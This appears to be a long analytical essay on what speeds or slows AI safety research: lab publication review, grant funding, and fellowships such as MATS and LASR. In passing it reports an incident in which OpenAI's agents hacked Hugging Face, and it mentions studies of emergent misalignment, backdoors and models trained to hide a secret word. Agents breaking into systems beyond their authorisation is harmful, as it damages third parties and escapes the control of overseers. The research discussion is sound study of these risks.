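In *Why I'm Leaving OpenAI and What I'm Doing Next*, Brundage says that so many people reviewed OpenAI's work from so many angles that he found it hard to publish on every topic he cared about. He thinks some limits are reasonable for a company, and says he worked on several versions of the publishing policy, but that the constraints had become too much for him.

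His account confirms that OpenAI had publication policies in writing. No frontier lab appears to have published such a policy, so outsiders can't find out how long approval is supposed to take or compare the rules with what staff describe.

Other former employees are more critical. Daniel Kokotajlo told Fortune (2024) that there was a "chilling effect" on people at OpenAI who tried to publish research on the risks of AGI (AI that can match people at most work). In Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, an unnamed former employee describes an "enormous apparatus" of policy, communications and legal staff who searched papers and posts for unflattering implications. He says most of the feedback from outside the research team was about how the work would look, not whether it was right, and that people avoid projects they don't expect to get cleared.

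A similar dispute in OpenAI's economic research team became public in late 2025. eWeek's *OpenAI Researcher Leaves, Accusing Company of Silencing Research* reports, citing WIRED's sources, that Tom Cunningham, who left the team that September, complained in a farewell message about its role as a "de facto advocacy arm" for the company. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Accused of Self-Censoring Research That Paints AI In a Bad Light* adds that the chief economist who led the team reportedly answered to the head of global affairs. The case is only indirect evidence about safety papers, because findings about lost jobs differ from experiments on model behaviour.

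OpenAI does publish unflattering safety results. For example, it let its own researchers release research that extended the work on emergent misalignment. *Announcing* also suggests a more ordinary reason why some work went unpublished. Its author joined the alignment team in January and found more safety research than expected, much of it too short or informal for the company's main blog. The new blog gave OpenAI a place to publish that work.

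### How far do companies steer safety research?

Researchers disagree about this, and the most detailed statements are unverified comments in online discussions. One commenter claimed that safety teams at most labs exist mainly to make the public less afraid and the models more obedient. An interpretability researcher answered that this was very false of Google DeepMind and Anthropic, and fairly false of OpenAI. In this researcher's view, much depends on the team, since some find useful work that the company won't resist while others just follow its incentives. Useful work can also match those incentives. For example, a company has good commercial reasons to stop its model from helping with a biological attack.

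The critic then conceded that the teams at DeepMind and Anthropic seemed wonderful from the inside, but argued that the companies still used the teams' work for other purposes. That complaint is about what the research achieves, and a team could be fast and free to choose its projects even if the critic were right.

A safety researcher at OpenAI said they had never met resistance to publishing work that draws attention to catastrophic risks, and thought the company published most of what little work it did on them. But they also said that OpenAI rewards people more for improving products than for writing papers, and openly prefers safety work that also makes models more useful. The researcher admitted to being unusually willing to ignore these incentives, and believed OpenAI had probably blocked other people's work. Another commenter replied that it had blocked several of their projects.

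Within AI companies, weak incentives to publish may hold back more papers than internal review does. If an experiment has already improved a product, its author may see little reason to spend another two months running controls and writing a paper. Outside teams have more reason to publish because they usually can't change a commercial model themselves, and a public paper is the main thing they have to show for their work.

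*On closed-door AI safety research*, a forum post, draws on several accounts to conclude that labs keep some safety research internal, but its author is much less sure why. The post lists public relations, the effort of writing things up, and the danger that others could misuse the results as possible reasons. It also points out that outside teams have to guess what the labs already know. This slows them down, because they can spend weeks on a question that a lab has answered privately.

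### Talking to people outside the company

Lab researchers may also need permission to discuss unfinished work. If Betley had been testing an unreleased model at a lab, he probably couldn't have told his wife about the odd rating without asking first.

A dispute at OpenAI has made these limits less certain. Around the start of October 2026, the company fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. In a statement carried by Financial Express (*OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after 'significant breach of trust'*), OpenAI's research leaders say the three broke clear policies on sensitive information and the company has never fired anyone for raising concerns.

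The researchers dispute this. Korbak was OpenAI's main technical contact for METR's investigation of the July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents hacked the AI company Hugging Face. He says OpenAI told him verbally that it fired him over how he communicated with METR, but gave no details. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he wrote in a post quoted in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). Neither side has published evidence that would settle the dispute.

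Until then, OpenAI seems to have allowed considerable openness. Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter* quotes the three as saying that staff could disagree openly and that the company encouraged them to consult independent safety organisations. According to thezvi's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, Korbak had even posted that he was unhappy with much of what OpenAI did, and very happy to be allowed to say so. In their open letter, the three ask OpenAI to set out how employees may work with outside groups. Unclear rules can slow work even if nobody enforces them, because a cautious researcher will ask permission before every conversation or skip it.

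*The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a Wall Street Journal story published by Hindustan Times, gives an example of such a conversation. Balesni wanted companies to agree not to build models whose reasoning people can't read. He says he got authorisation to discuss his proposal with Ryan Greenblatt, then at Redwood Research, and removed company secrets before sharing it.

Outside groups face similar limits when they work with a lab's internal systems. OpenAI ran a pilot in which researchers from METR and Redwood worked inside the company to assess its safety systems. METR said OpenAI had redacted some of the findings it could share. Anthropic has agreed to give METR staff "employee-like access" to its offices, tools and systems, but tells its employees not to discuss certain subjects, including model architectures, with them. A small team that accepts such access gives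 up some of its freedom from company review.

### What lab researchers get in return

Lab researchers work under these constraints, but they can sometimes study things that outsiders can't. After the Hugging Face hack, OpenAI's staff could read the agents' written reasoning to find out what had happened. METR needed the company's agreement, and Hindustan Times reports that people inside OpenAI argued about how much METR should see. An outside team has no speed advantage on a question like that because it can't start without permission.

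However, Transformer reports that some lab employees say they have little more access to models than academics do. Private access may also make no difference to an experiment like the insecure-code one, which used a public model.

Labs also have engineers and shared tools. Evans told Trazzi, for instance, that a company might help a researcher build a large dataset. A lab researcher who borrows a test program instead of spending three weeks writing one could make up the time lost to a launch or two.

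A lab result can also be useful without a paper. If a safety team finds a flaw in an unreleased model, it can tell the people training that model the same day. The company may then act on the finding very quickly, though nobody outside benefits. But in the interview that The Cognitive Revolution rebroadcast, Evans told Trazzi that even at a major lab, the best way to communicate a result is usually to put it on the internet, because people rarely build on work they can't easily find.

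### The checks that outside teams choose

Outside teams still have reasons to hold a paper back. Evans checked the reversal curse paper with someone at an AI company, and he has asked people in the field whether his work could do more for AI progress than for safety. He thinks the question applies to almost any work that explains how models behave, because the same understanding can make models more useful.

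He has chosen to publish his work. In 2024 he guessed that research like his had done little to advance the most capable models, partly because companies often improve them by trial and error, without knowing why a change works. And a result that stays private can do little for safety.

This consultation resembles company review, but Evans's group chose whom to ask and could ignore the advice. A lab's communications department may care about the company's reputation, whereas the person Evans consulted had to judge only one risk. Evans didn't say how long the consultation took. The weakness is that a group in a hurry can skip this step or ask someone likely to agree.

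Truthful AI has also used its freedom to work more slowly. It delayed *Tell Me About Yourself* to run extra experiments, which led to the discovery of emergent misalignment. A manager preparing for a launch might have asked for the finished paper and moved the team to other work.

### Which interval gets shorter?

A rough calculation indicates how much each constraint could matter. The example project has a three-week pilot followed by 14 weeks of controls and writing, which is within the range for emergent misalignment. The launch figures from above and the two-week review are invented, and the embargo is the longest delay reported at DeepMind.

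| Situation | Weeks to first result | Weeks from result to publication | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No launches or company review | 3 | 14 | 17 |
| Two-week review | 3 | 16 | 19 |
| A sixth of working time lost to launches | 3.6 | 16.8 | 20.4 |
| Both launches and a two-week review | 3.6 | 18.8 | 22.4 |
| Six-month embargo, no launches | 3 | 40 | 43 |

In this example, launches hardly delay the first result, because a launch is unlikely to interrupt only three weeks of work. A team could still lose two weeks if a launch fell in the middle of its pilot. Ordinary launches and review together add 5.4 weeks, and a lab team would make up over half of that if shared tools saved it three weeks.

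Freedom from company review mainly shortens time to publication, especially for papers that a company would consider sensitive. An outside team could publish those months sooner, but its advantage on a routine safety paper may be a few weeks or nothing. No lab has released the figures needed to tell which. Even without an embargo, Truthful AI needed at least twelve weeks to publish its emergent misalignment paper, and a lab team would have had to do most of the same experiments and writing.

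## Do small, flexible grants buy speed?

A team outside the labs doesn't have to work around product launches, but it has to raise its own money. Computing for an experiment may cost only $60, while the researchers need salaries for the months they spend running controls and writing.

A grant can save time by arriving quickly or by letting the team change its plans. In the earlier example, a team with three-week pilots and a 30% success rate waits ten weeks on average for a success. If it had to apply for money before every pilot and wait nine weeks for an answer, each pilot would take twelve weeks and the average wait would be 40. If it applied once for a year's salaries and could then work on whatever looked best, it would wait for funding only once, and the average would be 19 weeks. So freedom to change course should matter more than a quick decision, unless the team runs out of money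 while it waits.

Truthful AI had this kind of freedom in principle, because its main grant funded a whole research group, but neither Evans nor Betley credits the grant's terms for the team's speed.

### Who pays small safety groups

Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, is by far the largest funder of AI safety. The *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*, a 2026 overview whose figures are often best guesses, puts its 2025 spending in the field at $400 million over 226 grants, an average of about $1.8 million. Applicants to Coefficient Giving's *Request for Proposals* for technical safety research, which closed in 2025, first submitted a 300-word outline, and only promising applicants had to write more. It offered quicker decisions on some grants for computing and API costs.

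The Survival and Flourishing Fund organises grants funded mainly by Jaan Tallinn. Its main round is slow, so it also gives budgets to "speculators", who can approve smaller, earlier Speculation Grants. The fund reports that over 95% of the applications it evaluated in past rounds had received one. An application normally needs a Speculation Grant to enter the round, so this figure is not an acceptance rate.

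The Long-Term Future Fund was the usual source of grants for individuals and new projects. From 2017, it made more than 820 grants worth just under $35 million, an average of about $43,000. Its managers announced in 2026 that they were closing it. In *Closing the LTFF*, the fund's outgoing lead explains that the managers had other work they considered more valuable, and that grants to individuals and companies took a lot of legal effort. *EA Funds is launching the Transformative AI Fund* describes the successor, which has a full-time team but started with only about $1 million.

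Regranting is the quickest route to funding. A platform gives a budget to someone who knows the field, and that person decides alone what to fund. Manifund, the best-known of these platforms, made 146 such grants between April 2025 and June 2026, according to its *Where regrantors give*. About three quarters were for $10,000 or less. In May 2026, for example, Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research gave $7,000 to a project on emergent misalignment, and Neel Nanda gave $19,000 to one on subliminal learning.

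A newer platform, Lightcone Commons, tries to combine a large round with quick individual grants. Oliver Habryka, who runs it, describes the method in *Lightcone Commons* (2026). Several donors read the same pool of applications, and when two of them want to fund the same project, they split the cost in proportion to their budgets. A "direct grantor" can also give a team $10,000 immediately. If the next round awards that team money, the first $10,000 goes back into the grantor's budget.

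Many of these teams also need a fiscal sponsor, a charity that receives the grant for them and handles payments and legal duties. Effective Ventures did this for Truthful AI. The Survival and Flourishing Fund won't recommend money for an individual without a sponsor, and the sponsorship agreement has to be in place before the individual applies. Lightcone Commons provides sponsorship itself if the work counts as charitable.

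| Source | Typical size | Time to a decision | Duties and conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manifund regrants | mostly $10,000 or less | sometimes days | the grant is public |
| Transformative AI Fund | under $150,000 | no stated time yet | public listing, unless the work needs privacy |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | about $390,000 on average in 2025 | up to a month for most Speculation Grants; about five months for the 2026 main round | no reports to the fund; results open-source by default |
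| Lightcone Commons | varies; $15–25 million expected in the first round | two months in the first round; one to two weeks planned for direct grants | basic checks before payment |
| Coefficient Giving's 2025 call | $50,000 to $5 million | two weeks for the outline, about two months for the full proposal | legal checks before payment |
| Thinking Machines | from $5,000 in credits; up to $50,000 for safety work | about a week for the research grants | credits pay only for Tinker |

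Money can arrive months after a grant is approved. The Survival and Flourishing Fund says charities typically get paid within about 20 business days of approval, but checks by the institution holding the donor's money can add one to three months. The fund generally doesn't track what grantees do afterwards, although the organisation that pays them may ask for reports.

### Computing credits

Thinking Machines, the company behind the Tinker fine-tuning service, began offering research grants about a month after Tinker launched. It reviews applications as they come in and aims to reply within a week. The smallest grant is $5,000. At the prices given earlier, that would cover training all 28 models in the emergent misalignment comparison about 15 times on the trillion-parameter Kimi-K2.6, or more than 160 times on Qwen3-8B.

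In 2026 Thinking Machines added credits of up to $50,000 for safety research on open-weight models. Its *Announcing Safety Research Grants* suggests topics such as when narrow training causes broad misbehaviour and whether safeguards can survive further fine-tuning.

Thinking Machines benefits from this. Researchers who build their experiments on Tinker may keep paying for it when the credits run out, and the company had just released its own open-weight models, so it would gain from evidence that people can release such models safely. Its list does include work that could embarrass it, such as measuring the worst an attacker could do with a released model. The bias is more likely to affect which projects people attempt than what they find, because a team with free credits for open models has less reason to study closed ones.

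Credits also can't cover salaries. They help most when a team already has the staff it needs and wants to run more experiments than it can afford.

### How academic grants compare

US government research grants take longer to get. A scientist who sends a new application to the National Institutes of Health in early February can normally start work in September at the earliest. Private money for academics can also come in large, planned awards. Ohio State's *Event Recap* lists $300,000 to $1 million from the foundation Schmidt Sciences for methods to detect and steer deceptive behaviour in language models.

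Paperwork also slows federally funded research. The Federal Demonstration Partnership, an association of US universities and government agencies, surveyed more than 11,000 lead researchers in 2018. On average, the researchers estimated that administrative requirements took up about 44% of the time they had for federally funded research. At that rate, 14 weeks of research would take a lead researcher 25 weeks.

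That figure overstates what a safety team saves by avoiding such grants. The researchers estimated their own time, and people who resent paperwork may have been more likely to respond. The total includes work such as getting approval for animal experiments, which a team that tests language models never has to do. It also covers only the lead researchers, and in many laboratories students and junior staff run the experiments. A small non-profit without a university office may have to do more of its own accounting, unless a sponsor does it.

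### Fast Grants

The best-known test of fast funding comes from outside AI safety. In April 2020 the economist Tyler Cowen, the technology executive Patrick Collison and the bioengineer Patrick Hsu started Fast Grants to pay for research on COVID-19. The application took under half an hour. They made the first decisions within 48 hours and later ones within two weeks. Recipients had to publish open preprints and send a one-paragraph update each month.

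*What We Learned Doing Fast Grants* (Collison, Cowen and Hsu, 2021), published after more than 260 grants, reports a survey of recipients. About 32% said the money sped up their work by a few months, and 64% said the work would not have happened without it. In the same survey, 57% said they normally spent more than a quarter of their time applying for grants, and 78% said they would change their research "a lot" if they could spend their existing funding however they liked.

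These answers come from recipients replying to the people who had just paid them, and nobody compared the recipients with similar applicants who were turned down. A scientist who says the work would not have happened without the grant may not know whether another funder would have supported it a month later. Most recipients already had a laboratory and a salary, so they could start as soon as the money came. Someone who has to leave a job first can't start as quickly after a 48-hour decision.

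### HHMI investigators and NIH-funded scientists

The main evidence on freedom to change plans is *Incentives and Creativity* (2011), by Pierre Azoulay, Joshua Graff Zivin and Gustavo Manso, which compares two ways of funding biomedical research in the United States. The NIH usually funds a defined project for three to five years and may not renew the grant if the scientist has little to show. The Howard Hughes Medical Institute (HHMI) funds a person rather than a project, for five years at a time. It tends to be lenient at the first review, and if it ends the appointment, it phases the money out over two years.

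The economists compared how output changed for two groups: 73 scientists whom HHMI appointed in the mid-1990s, and 393 who had won prestigious early-career prizes but not an HHMI appointment, and who mostly relied on the NIH. They gave more weight to the prize-winners whose earlier careers most resembled those of the HHMI group.

The HHMI scientists published about 39% more papers than this comparison predicted, and 96% more papers in the top 1% for citations. They also published 35% more "flops", papers cited less than anything they had written before the appointment. Azoulay and colleagues take this as a sign of more risk-taking. But flops rose by about as much as total output, so the average paper was no more likely to be a flop, while its chance of reaching the top 1% increased.

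HHMI picks scientists whom it expects to do something remarkable, and its judges can see letters and unpublished plans. If the judges choose well, the scientists they pick would have outperformed the comparison group anyway, and matching the two groups on past papers can't remove that advantage. An appointment also brings prestige and a good deal of money, so even a perfect comparison would not show how much the freedom contributed.

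Neither study is very direct evidence for the typical small safety grant. HHMI offers security for years, and Fast Grants gave extra money to people who mostly had security already, but a researcher living on $10,000 from a regrantor has freedom for a couple of months.

### Slow answers and short runways

*The Grant Decision Boundary* describes a $40,000 stipend for an eight-month project as a typical borderline case for the Long-Term Future Fund. A researcher on that stipend who next applies to a funder that takes five months to answer has to apply after three months, before there is much to show, to hear back by the time the stipend ends. The 2026 main round of the Survival and Flourishing Fund closed in April, with answers expected in September and payment possibly as late as December, eight months after the deadline. To be sure of having that money when the stipend ends, the researcher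 would have to apply on the stipend's first day.

A commenter complained that applicants to Lightcone Commons would wait two to five months for a decision. The reply was that the average would be closer to two months once applications stayed open all the time. But on the published timetable, anyone who applies just after the August deadline hears in late January, five months later, and only those who apply just before the next deadline wait two months. If applications arrive evenly, the average wait is three and a half months. Monthly rounds, which the organisers hope to introduce in 2027, would shorten it, and so would the direct grants if they become common.

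Large funders have little reason to solve this problem. *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, a recruiting post for Coefficient Giving, says a new grantmaker there would probably direct more than $30 million in the first year. At $50,000 per grant, that would take 600 decisions, more than two every working day. *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026), by Coefficient Giving, says the funder now decides faster but also gives bigger grants. A team of four that needs $50,000 may gain little from either change.

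### Few donors and light checks

The bulletin attributes roughly $540 million to the main funders for 2025. Nearly three quarters of it came from Coefficient Giving, which relies mainly on one couple, Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna. New platforms don't necessarily bring in new donors. Moskovitz and Tallinn had tentatively promised about $15 million of the $24 million lined up for the first Lightcone Commons round, and $10 million of that depended on other people matching it. If one of these donors loses interest in a subject, a small team working on it may have nowhere else to apply.

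Money from the AI companies would spread the risk, but it could make outside teams less independent. The bulletin forecasts that the OpenAI Foundation, which owns a large stake in OpenAI, will give $250 million in 2026. OpenAI also supplied £5.6 million of the £27 million that UK AISI and its partners had raised for alignment research. A team that depends on such grants has no company lawyers reading its drafts, but it may still hesitate to publish something that makes its funder look bad.

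Funders who decide quickly also know less about the people they fund. The writer Scott Alexander, who runs a small-grants programme for projects of all kinds, says in *ACX Grants Results 2025* (2025) that he turned down some good ideas because he couldn't evaluate them in enough depth. A regrantor could have funded them anyway, which may be sensible for very small grants. If an evaluator's time costs $800 a day, two days of checks would add 23% to the cost of a $7,000 grant but only 0.16% to the cost of a $1 million grant. The Transformative AI Fund expects most of its grants to achieve little and a few to achieve enough to justify the rest. This works only if the failures do no harm, and someone who can approve a grant alone has nobody to point out a danger they have missed.

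### Do grants make people fast, or find them?

Funders choose a small fraction of those who apply. Alexander's programme funded 42 of 654 applications, and UK AISI and its partners announced 60 grantees after receiving more than 800 applications. If the judges choose well, the winners would outperform the other applicants even without the money.

Funders' success stories are weak evidence that small grants buy speed. *Regranting in 2026*, Manifund's appeal for donations, describes a $143,000 grant that got Timaeus started in 2023. Timaeus later merged with Resolution, an alignment research organisation that received $160 million from Coefficient Giving, and Manifund values its original stake at 53 times what it paid. That valuation reflects how much later funders liked the organisation, not how quickly it produced research. Apollo Research, another of these success stories, had already raised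 $2 million elsewhere when Manifund's regrantors joined in, so it would have existed without them.

A $7,200 grant to Rob Long, who studies whether AI systems could be conscious, is a more convincing example. Long had an idea for a project but was unsure whether to ask for support. The regrantor Joel Becker paid for five weeks of his time, which Long would otherwise have spent applying for jobs. Becker could see what Long would have done without the money, although nobody knows when Long would have returned to the idea.

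A fairer test compares funded applicants with those who narrowly missed out. Brian Jacob and Lars Lefgren made this comparison for NIH applications from 1980 to 2000 in *The Impact of Research Grant Funding on Scientific Productivity* (2011). A grant worth about $1.7 million led to only one extra paper over five years, an increase of 7%. They suggest that many scientists who narrowly missed out found money elsewhere.

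A newcomer to AI safety who narrowly misses a $10,000 grant has fewer other sources of funding, and may take an ordinary job instead. A small grant could therefore have a much larger effect in AI safety, mostly by determining whether the work happens at all. Nobody seems to have measured this effect. Lightcone Commons could make it measurable because its evaluators rank the projects, so someone could later compare those just above the cut-off with those just below.

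## How do fellowships produce papers in about three months?

A fellowship gives a newcomer a research question and someone to discuss it with, whereas a small grant can cover living costs but provides neither. Fellowships also supply an office, computing and a fixed end date. MATS (originally ML Alignment & Theory Scholars) runs one in Berkeley and London, and LASR Labs (London AI Safety Research) runs another in London. Each offers about three months of full-time research, although fellows often finish their papers months after the main programme ends.

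### How fellows get a project

About 2,200 people applied to MATS for summer 2026, and roughly 120 received offers. In an analysis of its own selection process, MATS explains that a language model first screened out applicants who clearly fell short and then graded the rest. For experimental research, MATS combined the grades into one score:

score = 0.50 × research skills + 0.35 × technical skills + 0.15 × soft skills

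It counted research skills at full value if the applicant's experience directly matched the work they were applying for, at 85% if it was adjacent and at 60% if it was distant. An applicant with 80 out of 100 on everything would therefore score 80 if their experience was direct and 64 if it was distant. The roughly 600 highest-scoring applicants could then apply to individual mentors, who ranked them.

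MATS closed applications for its next cohort on 6 September 2026, and the programme begins on 19 January 2027, more than 19 weeks later. A mentor who needs help with an experiment this month can't get it by recruiting a new fellow.

Once fellows arrive, mentors supply most of the research questions. In the "megastream", the largest shared group of mentors at MATS, Anthropic opens the programme with a session where dozens of researchers from Anthropic, OpenAI, Redwood Research and elsewhere pitch projects. Fellows try some of these for about a week, and from week 2 they work under whoever pitched the project they are assigned. Other mentors propose a short list of projects or choose the direction themselves. Fellows can therefore start before they have learned to choose problems, the skill Nanda expects beginners to take longest to learn.

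Fellows meet their mentor for at least an hour a week. Most also meet weekly with a research manager, who helps them plan and deal with obstacles. Fellows traditionally submit a research plan halfway through and present their work at a symposium at the end. For the coming cohort, MATS advertises a $19,200 stipend, along with free housing, food and $24,000 of computing, which would pay for the main emergent misalignment comparison about 13 times.

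The time that research managers save is hard to estimate. In a winter 2023–24 survey, the median fellow told MATS that the managers had helped them accomplish 10% more and gain 10 productive hours. Ten hours is only 2 or 3% of a programme of 10 to 12 full-time weeks, so at least one of the answers is unreliable.

### Four people on one paper

LASR Labs organises its programme around writing a paper. In 2024, each team of four worked on one paper for 12 weeks. Teams now have three or four members, and the programme lasts 13 weeks, including a first week spent comparing possible projects. *Apply to LASR Labs by March 30th!* (Nawab, 2026) gives the payment as £11,000 per participant for the summer 2026 cohort, and this will rise to £15,000 for the cohort that starts in January 2027.

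LASR gets papers out in three months partly by putting several people on each one. Four people working for 12 weeks put in 48 person-weeks, nearly a year of one person's time. A team of four also avoids much of the coordination that slows larger groups.

Pivotal Research's fellowship in London lasts nine weeks, and the Astra Fellowship, through which Evans recruits, lasts six months.

| Programme | Main phase | Who works on a project | What can follow |
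|---|---|---|---|
| MATS | 10–12 weeks | one or a few fellows with a mentor | a 6–12 month extension for about 80% of those who apply |
| LASR Labs | 13 weeks | three or four people with a supervisor | some continue with their supervisor |
| Pivotal | 9 weeks | a fellow with a mentor | up to 6 months more, for about 90% of applicants in the last cohort |
| Astra | 6 months | a fellow in a group such as Truthful AI | a permanent job for some |

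Pivotal says extensions have become a substantial part of what it offers. Nine in ten applicants get an extension, so the main phase is more like the first stage of a longer project than a complete project.

### Nanda's stream

A MATS "stream" is one mentor, or several who work together, and their fellows. Neel Nanda's has an extra stage, which makes it a useful example of how long the whole process takes. Ha (2025), in *Neel Nanda's MATS Summer 2026 Applications Open!*, gave this schedule:

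| Date | Stage | People |
|---|---|---|
| 23 December 2025 | applications due | |
| about 12 January 2026 | first decisions | |
| 2 February – 6 March | exploration phase, online | about 32 |
| mid-March | second decisions | |
| 1 June – 21 August | research phase, in person | about 8 |

The exploration phase lets Nanda see how people do research before he commits to working with them for a summer. In MATS's winter 2023–24 version, a month of remote training ended in a research sprint, and Nanda used the results to help choose whom to work with. Following up an odd result well during a sprint is better evidence of research taste than a good application.

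This way of choosing people takes a lot of time, though. The first five weeks take up 160 person-weeks, with 32 participants, compared with 96 for the eight who stay for the twelve-week research phase. The 24 or so who leave in March have had some training, and Arthur Conmy, another MATS mentor, plans to interview sprint participants whom Nanda doesn't take. The process takes more than 34 weeks from the application deadline to the end of the research phase, and a successful applicant spends 17 of them in the programme.

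### How Activation Oracles came about

Karvonen, who led the Activation Oracles project, joined MATS in April 2024 and worked on interpretability under Nanda. He then won a one-year independent research grant and joined Evans's stream in summer 2025.

That cohort held its symposium on 22 August 2025. The MATS (2025) project list includes Karvonen's attempt to train models to introspect, which found some ability in a narrow setting "but no generalization". *Activation Oracles* (Karvonen, Chua and colleagues, 2025) came out as a preprint on 17 December, almost 17 weeks after the symposium. The two projects look related, but it isn't clear that one grew out of the other.

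The preprint builds on LatentQA, a method that Alexander Pan and colleagues proposed in 2024. As a language model reads text, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers for each token, called an activation. Karvonen and colleagues copied activations from one model into a second model and trained the second to answer questions about them. If v is the copied activation and h is the second model's own activation at that point, they replaced h with

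h′ = h + ‖h‖ · v/‖v‖

where ‖h‖ and ‖v‖ are the lengths of the two vectors. The formula rescales v to the length of h, so that activations from different layers have a similar influence.

The training set had about a million examples. In some, the oracle had to answer a yes-or-no question, such as whether the original text was positive. In others, it had to predict the words just before or after the activations. The team then tested the oracle on a model trained to give hints about a secret word without saying it. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that used the model's internals.

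Training the oracle for an 8-billion-parameter model took 10 GPU hours, or about $30 at the rental price assumed earlier. People's time was scarcer. Karvonen ran most of the experiments and wrote the first draft, but the paper has eleven authors. Three of them, all at Anthropic, ran the experiments on Claude, whose internal state outsiders can't see. James Chua of Truthful AI trained the misaligned models. Julian Minder and Clément Dumas contributed a comparison based on a 2025 paper they wrote with colleagues, *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*.

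If Karvonen's 12 weeks in the main programme ended around the symposium, he released the preprint about 29 weeks after joining Evans's stream. Jorio Cocola and Dylan Feng, also Evans's fellows that summer, took about as long. At the symposium they presented "concept poisoning", a way to detect a model's internal states by training it to associate them with visible patterns in its output. Evans listed that project as a research update on a blog. Their preprint, on the different subject of unexpected generalisation and backdoors, came out on 10 December. All three fellows' work for the summer deadline resulted in posters and a blog post, and their papers came four months later.

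### A faster follow-up

Jan Bauer and Celeste De Schamphelaere started on a smaller project during the exploration phase of Nanda's stream in 2026. They set out to improve Karvonen's oracles, with Karvonen and Nanda as mentors. They released their preprint in June, between 17 and 21 weeks after the exploration phase began.

Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues could work quickly on *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) because they already had Karvonen's method and its code. They changed one part of the method at a time, such as the training questions or the layers that supplied the activations. They also built a set of tests, on which the oracle's score rose from 0.244 to 0.435, where guessing would score zero. The largest single gain came from a new set of questions and answers. Even so, in their forum post of the same title, they call the improvement in the oracle's abilities marginal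 and say the oracle is mainly easier to use.

MATS's alumni survey suggests that papers often come well after the main programme. In the third quarter of 2025, about 36% of the 33 respondents from the two newest groups had published something since MATS, compared with about 74% of the 53 respondents from the four groups before them. The summer programme ended only that August, so many of the newest alumni had not had time to finish. However, the samples are small, and some entries in the table look implausible, such as the one that puts all 18 respondents from the newest group at frontier labs.

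### Growing without hiring

Fellowships let Truthful AI take on more projects without a larger payroll. Evans had two colleagues on his staff in September 2025 and eight mentees that year. MATS pays for its fellows' living costs and computing, and handles their housing and visas. If a project fails, the fellow can move to another one or leave at the end of the programme, and Evans doesn't have to lay anyone off.

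Evans lists 24 people he mentored between 2023 and 2025. By September 2025, two had joined his staff, three were still at MATS, and the other 19 had moved on, four of them to Anthropic. Evans also uses fellowships to find permanent staff. He told applicants for Astra's January 2026 cohort that he expected to hire some fellows full-time.

These savings require more of the lead's time. Meeting with each of eight fellows for an hour a week fills a working day, not counting time spent reading drafts or looking at results. In the winter 2023–24 survey, 95% of MATS mentors said that time spent on an additional fellow would come out of their own projects. When the fellows move on, the lead also has to explain the group's methods to new people. Brooks warned of a similar problem when newcomers join a software project.

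This arrangement works best when a project divides into parts that a newcomer can finish within months. It also depends on continued outside funding. If MATS lost its funding, Truthful AI would lose much of its junior workforce and need larger grants to replace it.

### Would the fellows have published anyway?

MATS advertises more than 215 publications over the past four years, with over 17,000 citations and an h-index of 59. That is about 79 citations per paper, but they are spread unevenly. The h-index means that 59 papers have at least 59 citations each and the rest have at most 59. LASR says teams in recent cohorts had three papers in the main NeurIPS 2025 conference, including one selected for a talk. In 2024, it reported that four of the five groups in its previous cohort had papers accepted at conferences or workshops.

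These are the programmes' own figures, and more than one programme can claim the same paper. The paper by Minder and colleagues, for instance, lists both MATS and the Anthropic Fellows Program, which Anthropic runs itself, among its authors' affiliations. The totals also don't separate papers finished during the main programme from those finished a year later.

Surveys of alumni are also biased because people who did well are more likely to reply. In the 2025 survey, between 83% and 100% of respondents from each group worked at AI safety organisations. MATS reports that 75% of all alumni from before 2026 work in the field. The definitions may differ, but response bias would produce a gap in that direction. MATS acknowledges the bias and treats the survey results as an upper bound on the programme's effect.

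When MATS asked its winter 2023–24 cohort what they would have done without the programme, 24% said they would probably have done AI safety research on their own, and another 13% said they would have done it with a different mentor. A further 21% said they would have worked at an ordinary technology company. So MATS probably brought some people into the field, but over a third expected to do similar research anyway. MATS has since become more selective, accepting about 5% of applicants in summer 2026, down from 15% for that cohort. Its scoring formula favours applicants who have already done relevant research, who are also the most likely to publish without help.

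Karvonen, for example, was already the first author of three papers at major machine learning conferences when he joined Evans, and he would very likely have published something in 2025 even without another MATS cohort. But he had been in MATS for over a year by then, so the program may have contributed to his earlier papers. Evans's stream also gave him collaborators at Anthropic who could run experiments on Claude, which would have been hard for him to arrange alone.

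### What deadlines do to the research

Suppose a fellow in a 12-week fellowship gets a project at the start of week 2 and runs three-week pilots. If the first pilot fails, the second ends in week 7, leaving five weeks for controls and writing. If each pilot has a 30% chance of success, the chance that at least one of the two works is 51%. If each has a 10% chance, it is 19%. A fellow whose first pilot works has eight weeks left, but Truthful AI needed at least twelve weeks to check and write up emergent misalignment.

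Programmes can fit a paper into three months by choosing questions that will lead to one whatever the answer is. Testing a published method or building a benchmark usually produces a paper, while looking for an effect that may not exist often doesn't. Fellows also have their own reasons to prefer the safer projects. At the end of the winter 2023–24 programme, over 60% named their publication record as an obstacle to a career in the field. With a fixed end date, fellows are therefore probably more likely to choose follow-up work, and mentors have a reason to keep their most uncertain ideas for themselves.

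LASR's staff argue for working to a deadline. They set aside the first week for choosing a project because, they say, two equally well-executed projects can differ enormously in how much they matter. A week isn't long for this. LASR itself says that learning to recognise promising projects often takes many years, so the quality of the questions must depend mostly on the supervisors who suggest them. The staff also argue that three or four people working full-time can be more rigorous than one, and extra people do help with controls.

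MATS relies more on extensions. Promising fellows can apply for another 6 to 12 months, so they don't have to finish a project by the symposium. A fixed presentation date can also lead fellows to report disappointing results. Karvonen told the symposium that his models' introspection didn't generalise. Without a deadline, a researcher might have waited until something worked before saying so.

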